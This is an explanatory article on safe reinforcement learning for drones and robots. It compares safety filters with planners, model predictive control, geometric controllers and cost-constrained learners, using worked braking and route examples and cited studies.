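# Safe reinforcement learning for robots and drones: how safety filters compare with planners and learned controllers

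## What a safety filter does and what it is compared with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Researchers use it to teach robots to walk and drones to fly between trees. The program must make mistakes to learn, and even after training it can fail in situations it has not met before. A safety filter sits between the program and the motors and checks each command. If a command would lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable, the filter replaces it with another.

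The value of a safety filter depends on the alternatives. An engineer could instead use a conventional planner with no learning, train the program to avoid accidents by itself, or accept the accidents.

### Learning by trial and error

The usual formal description of the problem is the Markov decision process. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, which for a drone includes position, speed, attitude and nearby obstacles. An action is a command, such as a target velocity. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for a given state and action, and they account for wind and other disturbances. The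 reward function assigns a number to each step.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into a command. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish). Training normally maximises the expected value of a discounted return, Σ γᵏrₖ, where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end, but it also makes a distant crash count for less than an immediate one.

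Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a typical reward for a drone crossing a simulated forest in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*. The drone earns 100 points for coming within half a metre of its goal. It loses 50 for a collision and 20 for flying too high or too low, and smaller terms at every step encourage progress, clearance from obstacles and smooth flight. A reward like this sets how much a crash counts against an arrival. On the goal and collision terms alone, a drone that reaches its goal on four flights in five and crashes on the other averages 70 points per flight, while a drone that hovers at the start averages zero.

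The learner begins with a poor policy, runs episodes, and adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more likely. It also has to try actions it currently rates as worse, or it would never discover that some of them are better. Schoellig and colleagues show this on a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The learner has a set probability of picking a random push instead of the one it rates best, and its performance sometimes drops before it improves.

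Random exploration causes wear and damage on a real robot. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, warns that motors, gearboxes and structural parts must withstand this wear. The robot gradually wore holes in its own feet as it learned. Collisions do more damage than wear. In the experiments of *Robotic World Model* (2025), policies exploited small errors in a learned model of the robot and failed more than 20 times on average during online learning. Those failures happened in simulation, but on a large physical robot each one would have risked damage, and a person or another machine would have had to return the robot to its starting position.

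Researchers therefore commonly train policies in simulation, but *The Open Ant* also reports early policies that exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Such behaviour cannot carry over to the real robot.

### Why a robot that has not crashed may still be unsafe

Engineers start by specifying the states a robot must never enter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call the collection of these states the failure set. For a drone, it contains every state in which the drone touches an obstacle. Some states outside the failure set are also unsafe, because they lead into it whatever the robot does next.

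Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall a distance d away, with speed v and maximum braking a. Full braking stops it in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) before stopping. It can avoid the wall only if v²/(2a) is at most d. With braking of 5 m/s², a drone needs 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s and 8.1 m to stop from 9 m/s. If the faster drone is 8 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a collision is already certain. Even with full braking, it reaches the wall after 1.6 seconds, still moving at 1 m/s.

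*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same braking problem with the same limit of 5 m/s². It divides the states outside the failure set into safe states and potential collision states, separated by the curve d = v²/(2a).

That border is the edge of a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot inside the set forever. A safe set is a control-invariant set that contains no failure state, and the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form one. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so the margin between them stays constant and a drone that starts inside the set stays there. This is the drone's largest safe set because no command stops it sooner than full braking. Hsu and colleagues call the largest safe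 set the maximal safe set; *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the older name, viability kernel.

Smaller safe sets are easy to find but often useless. For example, all the collision-free states in which a robot stands still form a safe set, but a robot confined to it could not move. Much of the engineering effort in this field goes into finding safe sets large enough for the robot to do its job.

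### From proposed command to executed command

At each control step, the policy receives an observation and proposes a command, called the nominal action. The filter predicts the state this command would lead to and checks whether that state is in the safe set. If it is, the filter sends the command to the motors unchanged; otherwise, it sends a different one. The command sent to the motors is called the executed action, and a step on which the filter changes the nominal action is called an intervention.

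Suppose the drone is 3.2 m from the wall, moving towards it at 5 m/s, and can change its command ten times a second. If the policy proposes to coast, the drone will be 2.7 m away after one step and will need 2.5 m to stop, so the filter lets the command through. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s², the drone will be 2.675 m away at 5.5 m/s and will need 3.025 m to stop, so the filter must intervene. One design switches to full braking. Another searches for the permitted command closest to the proposal, which here is an acceleration of just under 1.9 m/s². Both keep the drone safe, but they affect the policy and the airframe very differently.

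Hsu and colleagues break every filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback controller, which is a trusted controller that brings the robot to a safe state. Before passing on a command, the filter confirms that the fallback controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. If the next command fails this check, the filter can still use the fallback it confirmed one step earlier. This protection requires a safe starting state and a fallback controller that works. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studied simulated learners that hand over to a recovery controller when they start to fall. When the recovery controller was below a certain quality, the robot fell roughly three times as often as a learner with no recovery controller, and earned almost no reward.

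Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter as one that always keeps the robot in the maximal safe set and leaves unchanged every command that already does so. For most robots, nobody can compute such a filter. A practical filter approves only the commands it can verify. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these are a subset of the commands that are in fact safe. The more safe commands a filter blocks, the more conservative it is, while a permissive filter blocks few of them.

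A safety filter's conservatism can be quantified. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that draws many random sequences of future commands and looks for one that keeps the robot safe after the policy's nominal action. When the filter intervenes, the probability that a randomly drawn sequence would have been safe is at most ε. If ε = 0, the filter overrides the policy only when no safe sequence exists.

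### Training, deployment and the strength of a guarantee

A filter can protect the robot while it learns, while it works, or both. Schoellig and colleagues kept one in place throughout training on the cart and pole, with the cart confined to positions between −1 and 2.4. The learner respected the limits and reached high returns after fewer interactions than an unfiltered learner, though this is one small teaching example. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 23.2-ton construction machine in a simulator with no regard to safety, and added the filter only for operation. Crashes in the simulator could not damage the machine, so training did not need a filter for protection, but a filter might still have changed what the policy learned.

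If a safety filter is used only during training, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions once the filter is removed, because the filter blocked those actions and the policy was never trained on their consequences. The optimality result of Oh and colleagues therefore applies to a policy that still runs through the same filter after training.

Safety claims also differ in strength. A hard guarantee means that the robot will never enter the failure set under any disturbance within a stated bound. If a tailwind could cut the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the designer must calculate with 4, and the stopping distance from 5 m/s grows from 2.5 to 3.1 m. The guarantee is still conditional, because it no longer holds in a stronger wind. Hsu and colleagues treat these conditions, which define where and how the robot may operate, as part of the claim.

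A probabilistic guarantee allows failure with a small probability δ, which may be stated per flight or per control step. A failure probability of 0.1 per cent per flight means an average of one crash in a thousand flights. The same probability per control step, on a flight of 500 steps with independent risks, means a crash on about 39 per cent of flights. Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees suit a robot vacuum cleaner, which can be allowed to bump into things occasionally, but are much warier of them for cars, where the rare events that a statistical assessment misses can be deadly.

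The weakest of these guarantees is that the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour, as defined by the designer, stays below a set limit. Zhang and colleagues, for example, penalise their drone for collisions and for flying closer to obstacles than a set distance, and cap the average penalty per step. A policy can meet such a cap and still crash on individual flights, so Oh and colleagues reject this formulation for systems where a single failure is catastrophic. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that offer hard guarantees during both training and operation.

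### The four standards of comparison

Studies of filtered learners use four comparators, and each answers a different question.

| Comparator | Source of its commands | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or optimal controller | Calculation from a model of the robot, often with a map | Does learning gain anything over conventional engineering? |
| Unconstrained learner | Training for reward alone, with no filter and no cost on violations | How many failures does the filter prevent, and what happens to the return? |
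| Cost-trained learner | Training with penalties or a limit on expected cost, without a filter | Could training alone have produced a policy that is safe enough? |
| Best safe policy | The highest return among policies that never violate the constraints | How much performance does the filter itself cost? |

A single study may use several baselines. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares success rates and speeds in simulation with those of Ego-Planner, a conventional planner for drones, and three learning-based systems. For indoor flights with a real drone, it uses a newer version of the planner as the baseline. Such comparisons can show which system flies better, but not whether the filter, the training method or the network made the difference, because all of them change at once.

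The unconstrained learner isolates the filter's effect better, but it is an unfair standard for performance because it may earn its return by doing what the constraints forbid. For example, suppose the drone starts at rest 10 m from the wall, can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s², and has to reach the wall as fast as possible. Without constraints, it accelerates all the way and arrives after 2 seconds at 10 m/s. The best safe policy accelerates for 5 m, brakes for 5 m and arrives at rest after 2.83 seconds. With a conservative filter that caps the speed at 3 m/s, the trip takes at least 3.93 seconds. This is 1.93 seconds longer than the unconstrained trip, but any safe method would add at least 0.83 seconds, so only the remaining 1.1 seconds are due to the filter.

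The best safe policy is therefore the right standard for measuring how much a filter reduces performance, but it is also the hardest standard to obtain. Outside simple problems like this one, nobody can write it down, so researchers rely on theory or on approximations from optimal control. The unconstrained optimum can never be worse than the best safe policy, because it can choose the same actions. A trained network, however, may fall well short of its optimum, which is how Oh and colleagues could find filtered learners that matched or exceeded unfiltered ones on simulated robot tasks without contradicting the arithmetic above.

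The comparison includes cost-trained learners because safety filters need a reliable model of how the robot moves, and many robots don't have one. A cost-trained learner can learn to avoid unsafe actions from experience, without such a model. If it is nearly as safe as a filtered learner, the effort of building a filter is hard to justify for a low-stakes task.

### Measures of performance and protection

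Return is the usual measure of a learner's task performance, but it depends on the reward function, so returns cannot be compared between studies that use different ones. Control engineers often prefer tracking error, the gap between the robot's intended path or speed and its actual one. Filters distort this measure because the corrections that keep the robot safe count as error. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a filter on a real quadrotor that was commanded to fly forward at 1 m/s down a cluttered hallway with a dead end. The filter steered it around two obstacles and over a third, then held it in a hover at the dead end. The hover counts as a tracking error of 1 m/s, although following the command exactly would have caused a crash.

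Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. It should be reported with a collision rate, because an attempt can fail without a collision. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports 180 attempts at drone missions by one learned controller with a filter, of which 94 succeeded, 33 ended in a collision and 53 did neither. On one mission, the filter raised the number of successes from 7 in 36 attempts to 20. The filter helped, but the 33 collisions show that a component called a safety mechanism does not necessarily prevent collisions.

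A violation is a step or an episode in which the robot breaks a stated constraint. Counting steps instead of episodes can change the violation rate tenfold. If one flight in a hundred spends 50 of its 500 steps too close to an obstacle, violations occur in 1 per cent of episodes and 0.1 per cent of steps. Researchers also have to name the constraint. The quadrotor in the hallway satisfied all the original constraints for the whole flight, but it slightly crossed the boundary of the safe set that its filter was enforcing. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations. Researchers studying protection during training count failures over the entire training run, as *SafeExplorer* does with falls.

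The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the filter changes the command. A high rate can come from an unsafe policy or a conservative filter, and it does not imply poor performance. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) examines an automatic assistant that shares control with a pilot and develops faults. In the fault scenarios, the filter was active 67 to 100 per cent of the time, yet tracking error stayed within 14 per cent of what the pilot achieved alone. Without the filter, the faults made tracking error 8 to 77 per cent worse.

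Interventions range from small corrections to emergency stops, so careful studies also report the size of corrections. In the earlier example, the filter that looked for the closest permitted command changed the proposed acceleration by about 3.1 m/s², and the one that switched to full braking changed it by 10 m/s². Roullier and colleagues report the mean corrections to speed and steering separately.

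They also measure chattering, or rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, by the mean rate at which commands change. Chattering arises when a policy keeps steering the robot toward the edge of the safe set. The filter pulls the robot back and returns control to the policy, then has to intervene again moments later. Abrupt commands can damage the transmission of a machine like the loader, so a filter may wear out the equipment even if it prevents every collision.

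Computing time matters because a correction may come too late to work. *FastBridge* (2026) reports four collision-free flights of a real quadrotor in which the control loop took 34.3 milliseconds on average and overran its time limit in 7 of 4,092 cycles. The median command was 81.5 milliseconds old. The drone heading for the wall at 5 m/s covers 41 centimetres in that time, so its filter would have to add that distance to the 2.5 m it needs for braking.

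## Planners and optimal controllers as the standard of comparison

Engineers can control many robots without learning. They write equations for how the robot moves, and a computer uses them to find commands that complete the task. A planner produces a path or a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. A controller turns the trajectory into motor commands and corrects errors as the robot moves.

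Schoellig and colleagues state the general problem as choosing a policy that minimises an objective J, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0, where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the command and wₖ is a disturbance such as wind. The function f models the robot, and g contains the constraints. In the example of the drone approaching a wall, f describes how braking changes the drone's speed and distance from the wall, while g rules out passing through the wall or braking harder than 5 m/s².

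### The case for planning with a model

The main advantage of planning is that engineers can write the constraints into the calculation. A crash penalty in a reward function is weighed against other rewards, so a learned controller may accept a small risk of crashing to fly faster. A solver with a hard constraint must reject any trajectory that breaks it in the model. If a drone has to fly under a lower ceiling, the engineer changes one number and the next plan uses the new limit. Schoellig and colleagues list constraint satisfaction among the guarantees available to model predictive control (MPC), but list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model.

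Planning also makes behaviour easier to inspect. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, say that systems are usually divided into planning and control largely because people can interpret the output of each part. After a collision, an engineer can check whether the planned trajectory passed through the obstacle or the drone strayed from a sound plan. A neural network that turns images directly into motor commands produces no planned trajectory to check.

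Finally, a planner does not need to learn about crashes by crashing, although tuning its controller still carries some risk. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers commonly tune quadrotor controllers near hover, partly because a crash in more dynamic flight could damage the hardware. But tuning adjusts only a handful of numbers, whereas training a network takes millions of trial steps.

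A constraint that a planner or optimal controller satisfies in its model will hold on the real robot only if the model, the map and the state estimate are accurate enough.

### Dynamic programming on a small model

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods as techniques for the same Markov decision processes, with nearly complementary advantages. Both methods approximate dynamic programming, as *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains. When a model has few states, dynamic programming can find the optimal policy exactly.

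The method works backwards from the goal. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from there:

V(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The cost of taking action a in state s is c(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The goal has a value of zero. If each step costs 1, a state one safe step from the goal has a value of 1, a state two safe steps away has a value of 2, and so on. The computer updates the value of every state until the values stop changing, then records the best action for each state.

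In an invented example, a robot must cross a building, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A corridor takes 10 steps, with a 2 per cent risk of a crash on the last step. A crash carries a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty for the corridor is 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 12. A detour takes 14 steps with no risk, so its penalty is 14, and the optimal route under dynamic programming is the corridor.

To find the best safe policy, the computer first deletes every action that could lead to a failure state. It then treats any state with no actions left as a failure too, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The remaining states form the model's largest safe set. Running the same calculation on this smaller model gives the detour, which has a cost of 14.

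This approach fails on a full drone model because there are too many states. A quadrotor's position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate require 12 numbers. With only ten possible values for each, the model has 10¹² states, and storing one four-byte value per state takes 4 terabytes. Including the obstacles would add more states. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the dynamic programming framework to continuous states, but solving these problems usually requires approximation.

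### Time-optimal trajectories computed in advance

One approximation is to compute a single trajectory instead of a policy for every state. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza, 2021) does this for drone racing, where the goal is to pass through a series of gates as quickly as possible. The method divides the flight into short intervals and solves for the total flight time, along with the drone's state and the thrust of each rotor at every interval. The only objective is to minimize the total time. Constraints make each state follow from the previous one according to the equations of motion and keep every rotor within its thrust limits.

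The gates are difficult to include because nobody knows in advance when the fastest flight will pass each one. Foehn and colleagues therefore give each gate a progress variable that starts at 1 and must reach 0 by the end. If μ is the drop in this variable at some point in the flight, the solver must satisfy

μ (‖p − p_gate‖² − ν) = 0, with 0 ≤ ν ≤ d²

where p is the drone's position and d is the permitted distance from the centre of the gate. Either μ is zero and no progress occurs, or the squared distance equals ν and the drone is within d of the gate. Further constraints enforce the order of the gates. The solver can then choose the path and the timing together.

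For a flight of two and a half laps, with 18 gate passages and 720 intervals, the calculation took about 40 minutes on a desktop computer. That is acceptable for a fixed race track but not for a forest the drone has never seen. The solver also guarantees only a local optimum, which means that no small change to the trajectory would make it faster, though a very different route might. To reduce this risk, Foehn and colleagues suggest first solving the problem for a point mass and starting the full calculation from that solution.

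A time-optimal trajectory also runs the rotors at their limits almost all the time, so a drone that a gust pushes off course may have no spare thrust to return. Foehn and colleagues planned for less thrust than their drone's maximum, which was about 4 times its weight. The computed lap took 5.81 seconds with a planning limit of 3.6 times the drone's weight, and 6.10 seconds with the limit of 3.3 that they used in one set of real flights. The lower limit increased the lap time by 5 per cent, and the slower trajectory was not optimal for the thrust the drone could actually produce.

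### Model predictive control

MPC repeatedly solves a smaller problem during the flight. The version that Sun, Romero and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control*, tested on a quadrotor works as follows:

1. The computer estimates the drone's current state.
2. It predicts the next second of flight in 20 intervals of 50 milliseconds, and searches for the rotor thrusts that keep the drone closest to a reference trajectory.
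3. The search respects the equations of motion and the limits on thrust and rotation rate.
4. The drone executes only the first command, and the computer starts again from the new state 10 milliseconds later.

Looking ahead is most useful when the drone cannot physically follow the reference trajectory exactly. In simulation, Sun and colleagues had a quadrotor try to follow 68 trajectories that exceeded its thrust limits. The average position error in the flights that did not crash was 0.40 m with MPC and 0.77 m with a controller that considered only one reference point at a time. MPC could cut a corner early to stay near the rest of the trajectory.

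MPC with a short horizon can also miss a collision that is already unavoidable. Suppose the drone with 5 m/s² of braking is flying at 9 m/s towards a wall, and its MPC forbids any collision within the next second. Full braking for one second takes the drone 6.5 m, so the solver finds an acceptable plan at any distance above 6.5 m. But the drone needs 8.1 m to stop, so between those distances the plan satisfies every constraint even though the drone will certainly crash. The usual remedy is to require the predicted trajectory to end in a control-invariant set, for example with enough distance left for braking. This gives MPC the same kind of protection as a safety filter.

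MPC also depends on the solver finding an answer in time, and its constraints do not help if the solver fails. Sun and colleagues found that MPC took an average of 2.7 milliseconds to compute each command, against 0.020 milliseconds for the simpler controller. When the simulated drone was 30 per cent heavier than its model, the MPC solver failed to converge and the drone crashed in roughly a tenth of flights, while the simpler controller did not crash. With a 50-millisecond delay in the state estimate, the crash rates were 68 per cent for MPC and 6.7 per cent for the simpler controller. The drone was capable of flying these trajectories, so the failures came from the mismatch between the model and the simulated drone.

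Contouring control, the version used for racing, follows a reference path without fixed times. The controller maximises progress along the path and penalises distance from it, so a delayed drone does not have to catch up with a moving target. *Race to Recovery* (2026) notes that researchers have used this method to race drones and cars, but describes learned policies as stronger at the limit of handling.

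### Geometric tracking controllers

A geometric controller applies fixed formulas to the difference between the drone's state and a given trajectory, without searching for a plan. The formulas come from *Control of Complex Maneuvers for a Quadrotor UAV* (Lee, Leok and McClamroch, 2010).

The controller multiplies the position and velocity errors by constants called gains, then adds the acceleration of the reference trajectory and the thrust needed to support the drone's weight. Suppose a drone has the right velocity but is half a metre behind a reference moving at constant speed. With a position gain of 10, which Sun and colleagues used in their related controller, the desired forward acceleration is 5 m/s².

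A quadrotor can push only along its own vertical axis, so it must tilt to accelerate forward. To gain 5 m/s² while opposing gravity, it has to lean 27 degrees and produce about 12 per cent more thrust than in a hover. The controller then compares the desired orientation R_d with the actual orientation R, both written as rotation matrices, and computes the attitude error

e_R = ½(R_dᵀR − RᵀR_d)^∨

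where the symbol ∨ turns the matrix into a vector of three numbers. The length of this vector is the sine of the angle between the two orientations. The controller applies a turning force that opposes both this error and the error in rotation rate, with further terms for the drone's inertia and the motion of the reference. A fixed matrix converts the total thrust and turning force into four rotor thrusts.

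Lee and colleagues proved that the attitude error shrinks exponentially if it starts below 180 degrees and the drone is not spinning too fast. At exactly 180 degrees the sine is zero, so the formula gives no correction. The proof covers recovery from nearly upside down, but the formulas don't account for rotor limits or obstacles, so a drone that follows its trajectory perfectly will still hit a wall if the trajectory passes through one.

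The method is nevertheless a common standard for flight control. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) uses it as a baseline that needs no training. The method's performance depends on its gains, which engineers often set by hand. Kunapuli and colleagues instead tuned eight gains automatically, using the same objective they used to train a learned controller. Without such tuning, a comparison partly reflects how much effort went into each controller.

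### Local planners for unknown surroundings

A drone in an unfamiliar forest needs a planner that works from what its camera has seen so far. *EGO-Planner* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that plans about 7 m ahead. The planner starts with a smooth curve towards the goal that ignores obstacles. About 25 control points shape the curve, and moving one bends the part nearby.

The planner then checks the curve against its map. Where the curve passes through an obstacle, a search algorithm finds a path around it, and the planner uses that path to decide which way to push each control point. It adjusts the points to reduce

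J = λₛJₛ + λ_cJ_c + λ_dJ_d

The three terms penalise sharp changes in motion, insufficient clearance, and speeds or accelerations beyond the drone's limits. The weights λ set their relative importance. Because the clearance term is a penalty and not a hard constraint, the planner repeatedly checks and adjusts the curve until it finds no collision.

If the finished curve is too fast for the drone, the planner slows down the whole curve. For example, when the speed limit is 3 m/s and the curve reaches 4.5 m/s at one point, every part takes 1.5 times as long, including the parts that were already slow. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the trajectories conservative, and that the planner can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the curve worse but a different route would be better. *EGO-Swarm* (2020), which extends the planner to groups of drones, shows four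 trajectories settling into different local minima around the same obstacles.

In return, Ego-Planner is fast enough to replan whenever the camera reveals a new obstacle. It averaged 0.81 milliseconds per plan in one set of simulations. In another set, it succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts on random maps.

Unseen space also creates a trade-off between speed and safety. Some planners require the drone to be able to stop within the space it already knows to be free, which limits its speed to 5.5 m/s with 3 m of known free space and 5 m/s² of braking. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) lets the main trajectory enter unknown space but always keeps a backup trajectory that stays in known free space. The backup does the same job as the fallback controller in a safety filter, so a planner and a filter can have many components in common.

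### What "optimal" means in a comparison

In the invented building, the unconstrained optimum, which may take risks, is the corridor at 12, and the best safe policy is the detour at 14. Dynamic programming can find both when the model is small. Nobody can compute either one for a drone with a camera in an unknown forest, because the calculation would have to cover every possible arrangement of trees as well as every state of the drone.

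A time-optimal trajectory is optimal, or at least locally optimal, for a simplified model. Song and colleagues point out that the time-optimal flight of a physical drone is unknown. They tested a precomputed trajectory in a simulator that used the planning model but added a 40-millisecond delay and random variations in thrust and drag. The drone averaged 4.92 seconds per lap, but only 44 per cent of the runs succeeded. With the same approach, the real drone crashed immediately after launch.

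Foehn and colleagues propose their method as a way to find the upper limit on performance, as a benchmark for other methods. This works if the model allows everything the real drone can do. A trajectory planned with reduced thrust does not give that limit, because a learned controller that uses full thrust could beat it and still be far from the true optimum.

MPC finds the best plan over a short horizon, usually for a substitute objective such as staying close to a reference. It can do this in milliseconds, but a series of good one-second plans may not produce a good flight. Ego-Planner's objective is further from the task because it rewards smoothness and clearance rather than directly counting successful arrivals. A geometric controller does not optimise anything during flight.

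Most drone papers nevertheless compare their learners with a planner of this kind, for practical reasons. Ego-Planner is free to download, runs on a small onboard computer and needs no map in advance. Beating it shows that a learner outperforms a serious practical alternative, but not how close the learner is to the best possible flight or how much its filter reduces performance.

### Splitting the performance gap

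To see what such a measurement would require, suppose the robot in the invented building now has a conservative safety filter that blocks part of the detour because it cannot verify that the way is clear. The best route the filter allows takes 18 steps. A policy trained with the filter takes 19 steps because its training was imperfect.

The policy therefore takes 7 more steps than the unconstrained optimum of 12. The safety constraint accounts for 2 of these, because even the best safe policy takes 14. The filter's conservatism adds 4 by forcing an 18-step route, and imperfect learning adds the last 1. An engineer could recover up to 4 steps with a more permissive filter and 1 with better training, but the other 2 are needed to avoid the corridor.

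A comparison with an unconstrained learner cannot reveal this split. Even if that learner finds the optimum exactly, the study has only two numbers, 12 and 19, and very different situations can produce them:

| Situation | Unconstrained optimum | Best safe policy | Best policy through the filter | Trained policy | Split of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative filter | 12 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 2 + 4 + 1 |
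| Long detour, perfect filter | 12 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 6 + 0 + 1 |
| Poor training, perfect filter | 12 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 2 + 0 + 5 |

Improving the filter would help only in the first row. In the second, almost all of the loss is unavoidable for any safe controller, and in the third, better training would remove most of it.

In practice, the unconstrained learner is imperfect too. If poor training raised its cost to 20, the filtered policy would appear better by 1, even though the constraint and the filter would still add 6 to the lowest achievable cost. Chance can also distort the result. The unconstrained learner has a 67 per cent probability of making 20 trips through the corridor without a crash. Its measured cost would then be 10 instead of 12, and the gap would appear to be 9.

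The penalty assigned to a crash also matters. If it is above 200, the corridor's average total penalty exceeds 14, so even the unconstrained optimum takes the detour. The constraint then adds no penalty, and the whole gap of 5 comes from the filter and the training.

Researchers who cannot compute the best safe policy can still separate some of these effects by running a planner that respects the constraints, with and without the filter. If the planner never violates a constraint without the filter, any extra time it takes with the filter is due to the filter's conservatism. Researchers can then run the learner with the same filter to compare it with the planner under the same restrictions.

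## Learning to avoid violations through penalties and cost limits

Unlike planners and safety filters, a learner trained on costs does not need a model of how the robot moves. Krasowski and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach, which they think has high potential where unsafe actions do little damage.

Costs can also cover almost any constraint. A filter has to predict a violation and find a command that prevents it, whereas a cost only requires a number after each step. An engineer can penalize a drone for noise, a hot motor or losing sight of a target without working out how its commands affect them. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses a learned cost weight for the constraints that its filter leaves out.

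Finally, the method adds no computation in flight, because the policy itself contains whatever the robot learned about safety during training. The forest drone that Zhang and colleagues trained has a main network of only 143,208 parameters, and no second program has to check its commands.

### A budget for expected cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

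maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cumulative cost, and d is the budget.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the flight, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the expected cost of a flight is the probability of a crash. A policy that crashes on average once in 100 flights has an expected cost of 0.01, so it just meets a budget of 0.01. Its operator should expect ten crashes in 1,000 flights, even though the policy satisfies the constraint.

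Discounting can make the budget much looser. Achiam and colleagues discount costs as they do rewards. With γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps into the flight counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a policy that crashed then on every flight would still be within the budget of 0.01. Averaging costs over time has a similar effect. A collision on one step of a 500-step flight adds only 0.002 to the average cost per step, which is what Zhang and colleagues cap.

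Some researchers use cost budgets above zero. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a policy for a simulated quadrotor with a failure tolerance of 0.025. Its theory uses undiscounted costs, but its training uses discounted costs for stability.

### Fixed penalties and early termination

The simplest way to train with costs is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtract the result from the reward. In the invented building from the previous section, a learner that finds the optimum takes the 10-step corridor, with its 2 per cent crash risk, if λ is below 200, and the safe 14-step detour if λ is above 200.

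With a crash budget of 0.01, the best policy picks the corridor at random on half its trips, averaging 12 steps and a crash rate of 1 per cent. No fixed weight makes this policy score higher than all others, because at a weight of exactly 200 every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

Small changes to the penalty weight can ruin a policy. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but penalized it for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot accumulated very large penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

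In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) found a similar trade-off with a simulated vehicle. The path it was meant to follow swung 2.5 m to either side, but the lane limit was 1.8 m. They trained ten policies per method and tested each on 1,000 episodes. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed within its limits in 1.8 per cent of episodes. A high penalty raised this to 100 per cent, but the typical sideways tracking error rose from 0.53 to 1.11 m. A penalty can therefore produce policies with no observed violations, but choosing its weight takes trial and error.

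Ending an episode at the first violation also acts as a penalty, because the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The engineer doesn't choose the size of this penalty, which depends on how much reward was left to earn. If the robot earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ = 0.99, it loses about 100 points of expected future reward. If the task would have ended ten steps later anyway, it loses less than 10.

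Termination backfires when rewards are negative, because a robot that loses a point on every step can improve its return by crashing immediately. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of this and assumes that rewards are always positive. Stopping at every small violation can also hinder exploration, so *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, makes the probability of termination proportional to the size of the violation. If future rewards are worth 100 points, a 10 per cent chance of termination lowers the expected return by 10 points. The robot can keep moving, because termination here affects only how the learner counts future rewards.

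### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method learns the weight along with the policy. It combines the return and the constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

and alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy while λ stays fixed. The second changes λ, now called the multiplier, according to the measured cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

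where η sets the size of the change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violations, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when it is under.

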